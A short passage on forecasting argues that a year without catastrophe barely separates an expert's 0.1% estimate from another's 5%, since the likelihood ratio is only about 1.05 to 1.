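Later events are unlikely to show whose reasoning was better. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a catastrophe in the coming year at 0.1% and another puts it at 5%. The first expert then gives a 99.9% chance of no catastrophe and the second gives 95%, so a year without one favours the lower estimate by only about 1.05 to 1.
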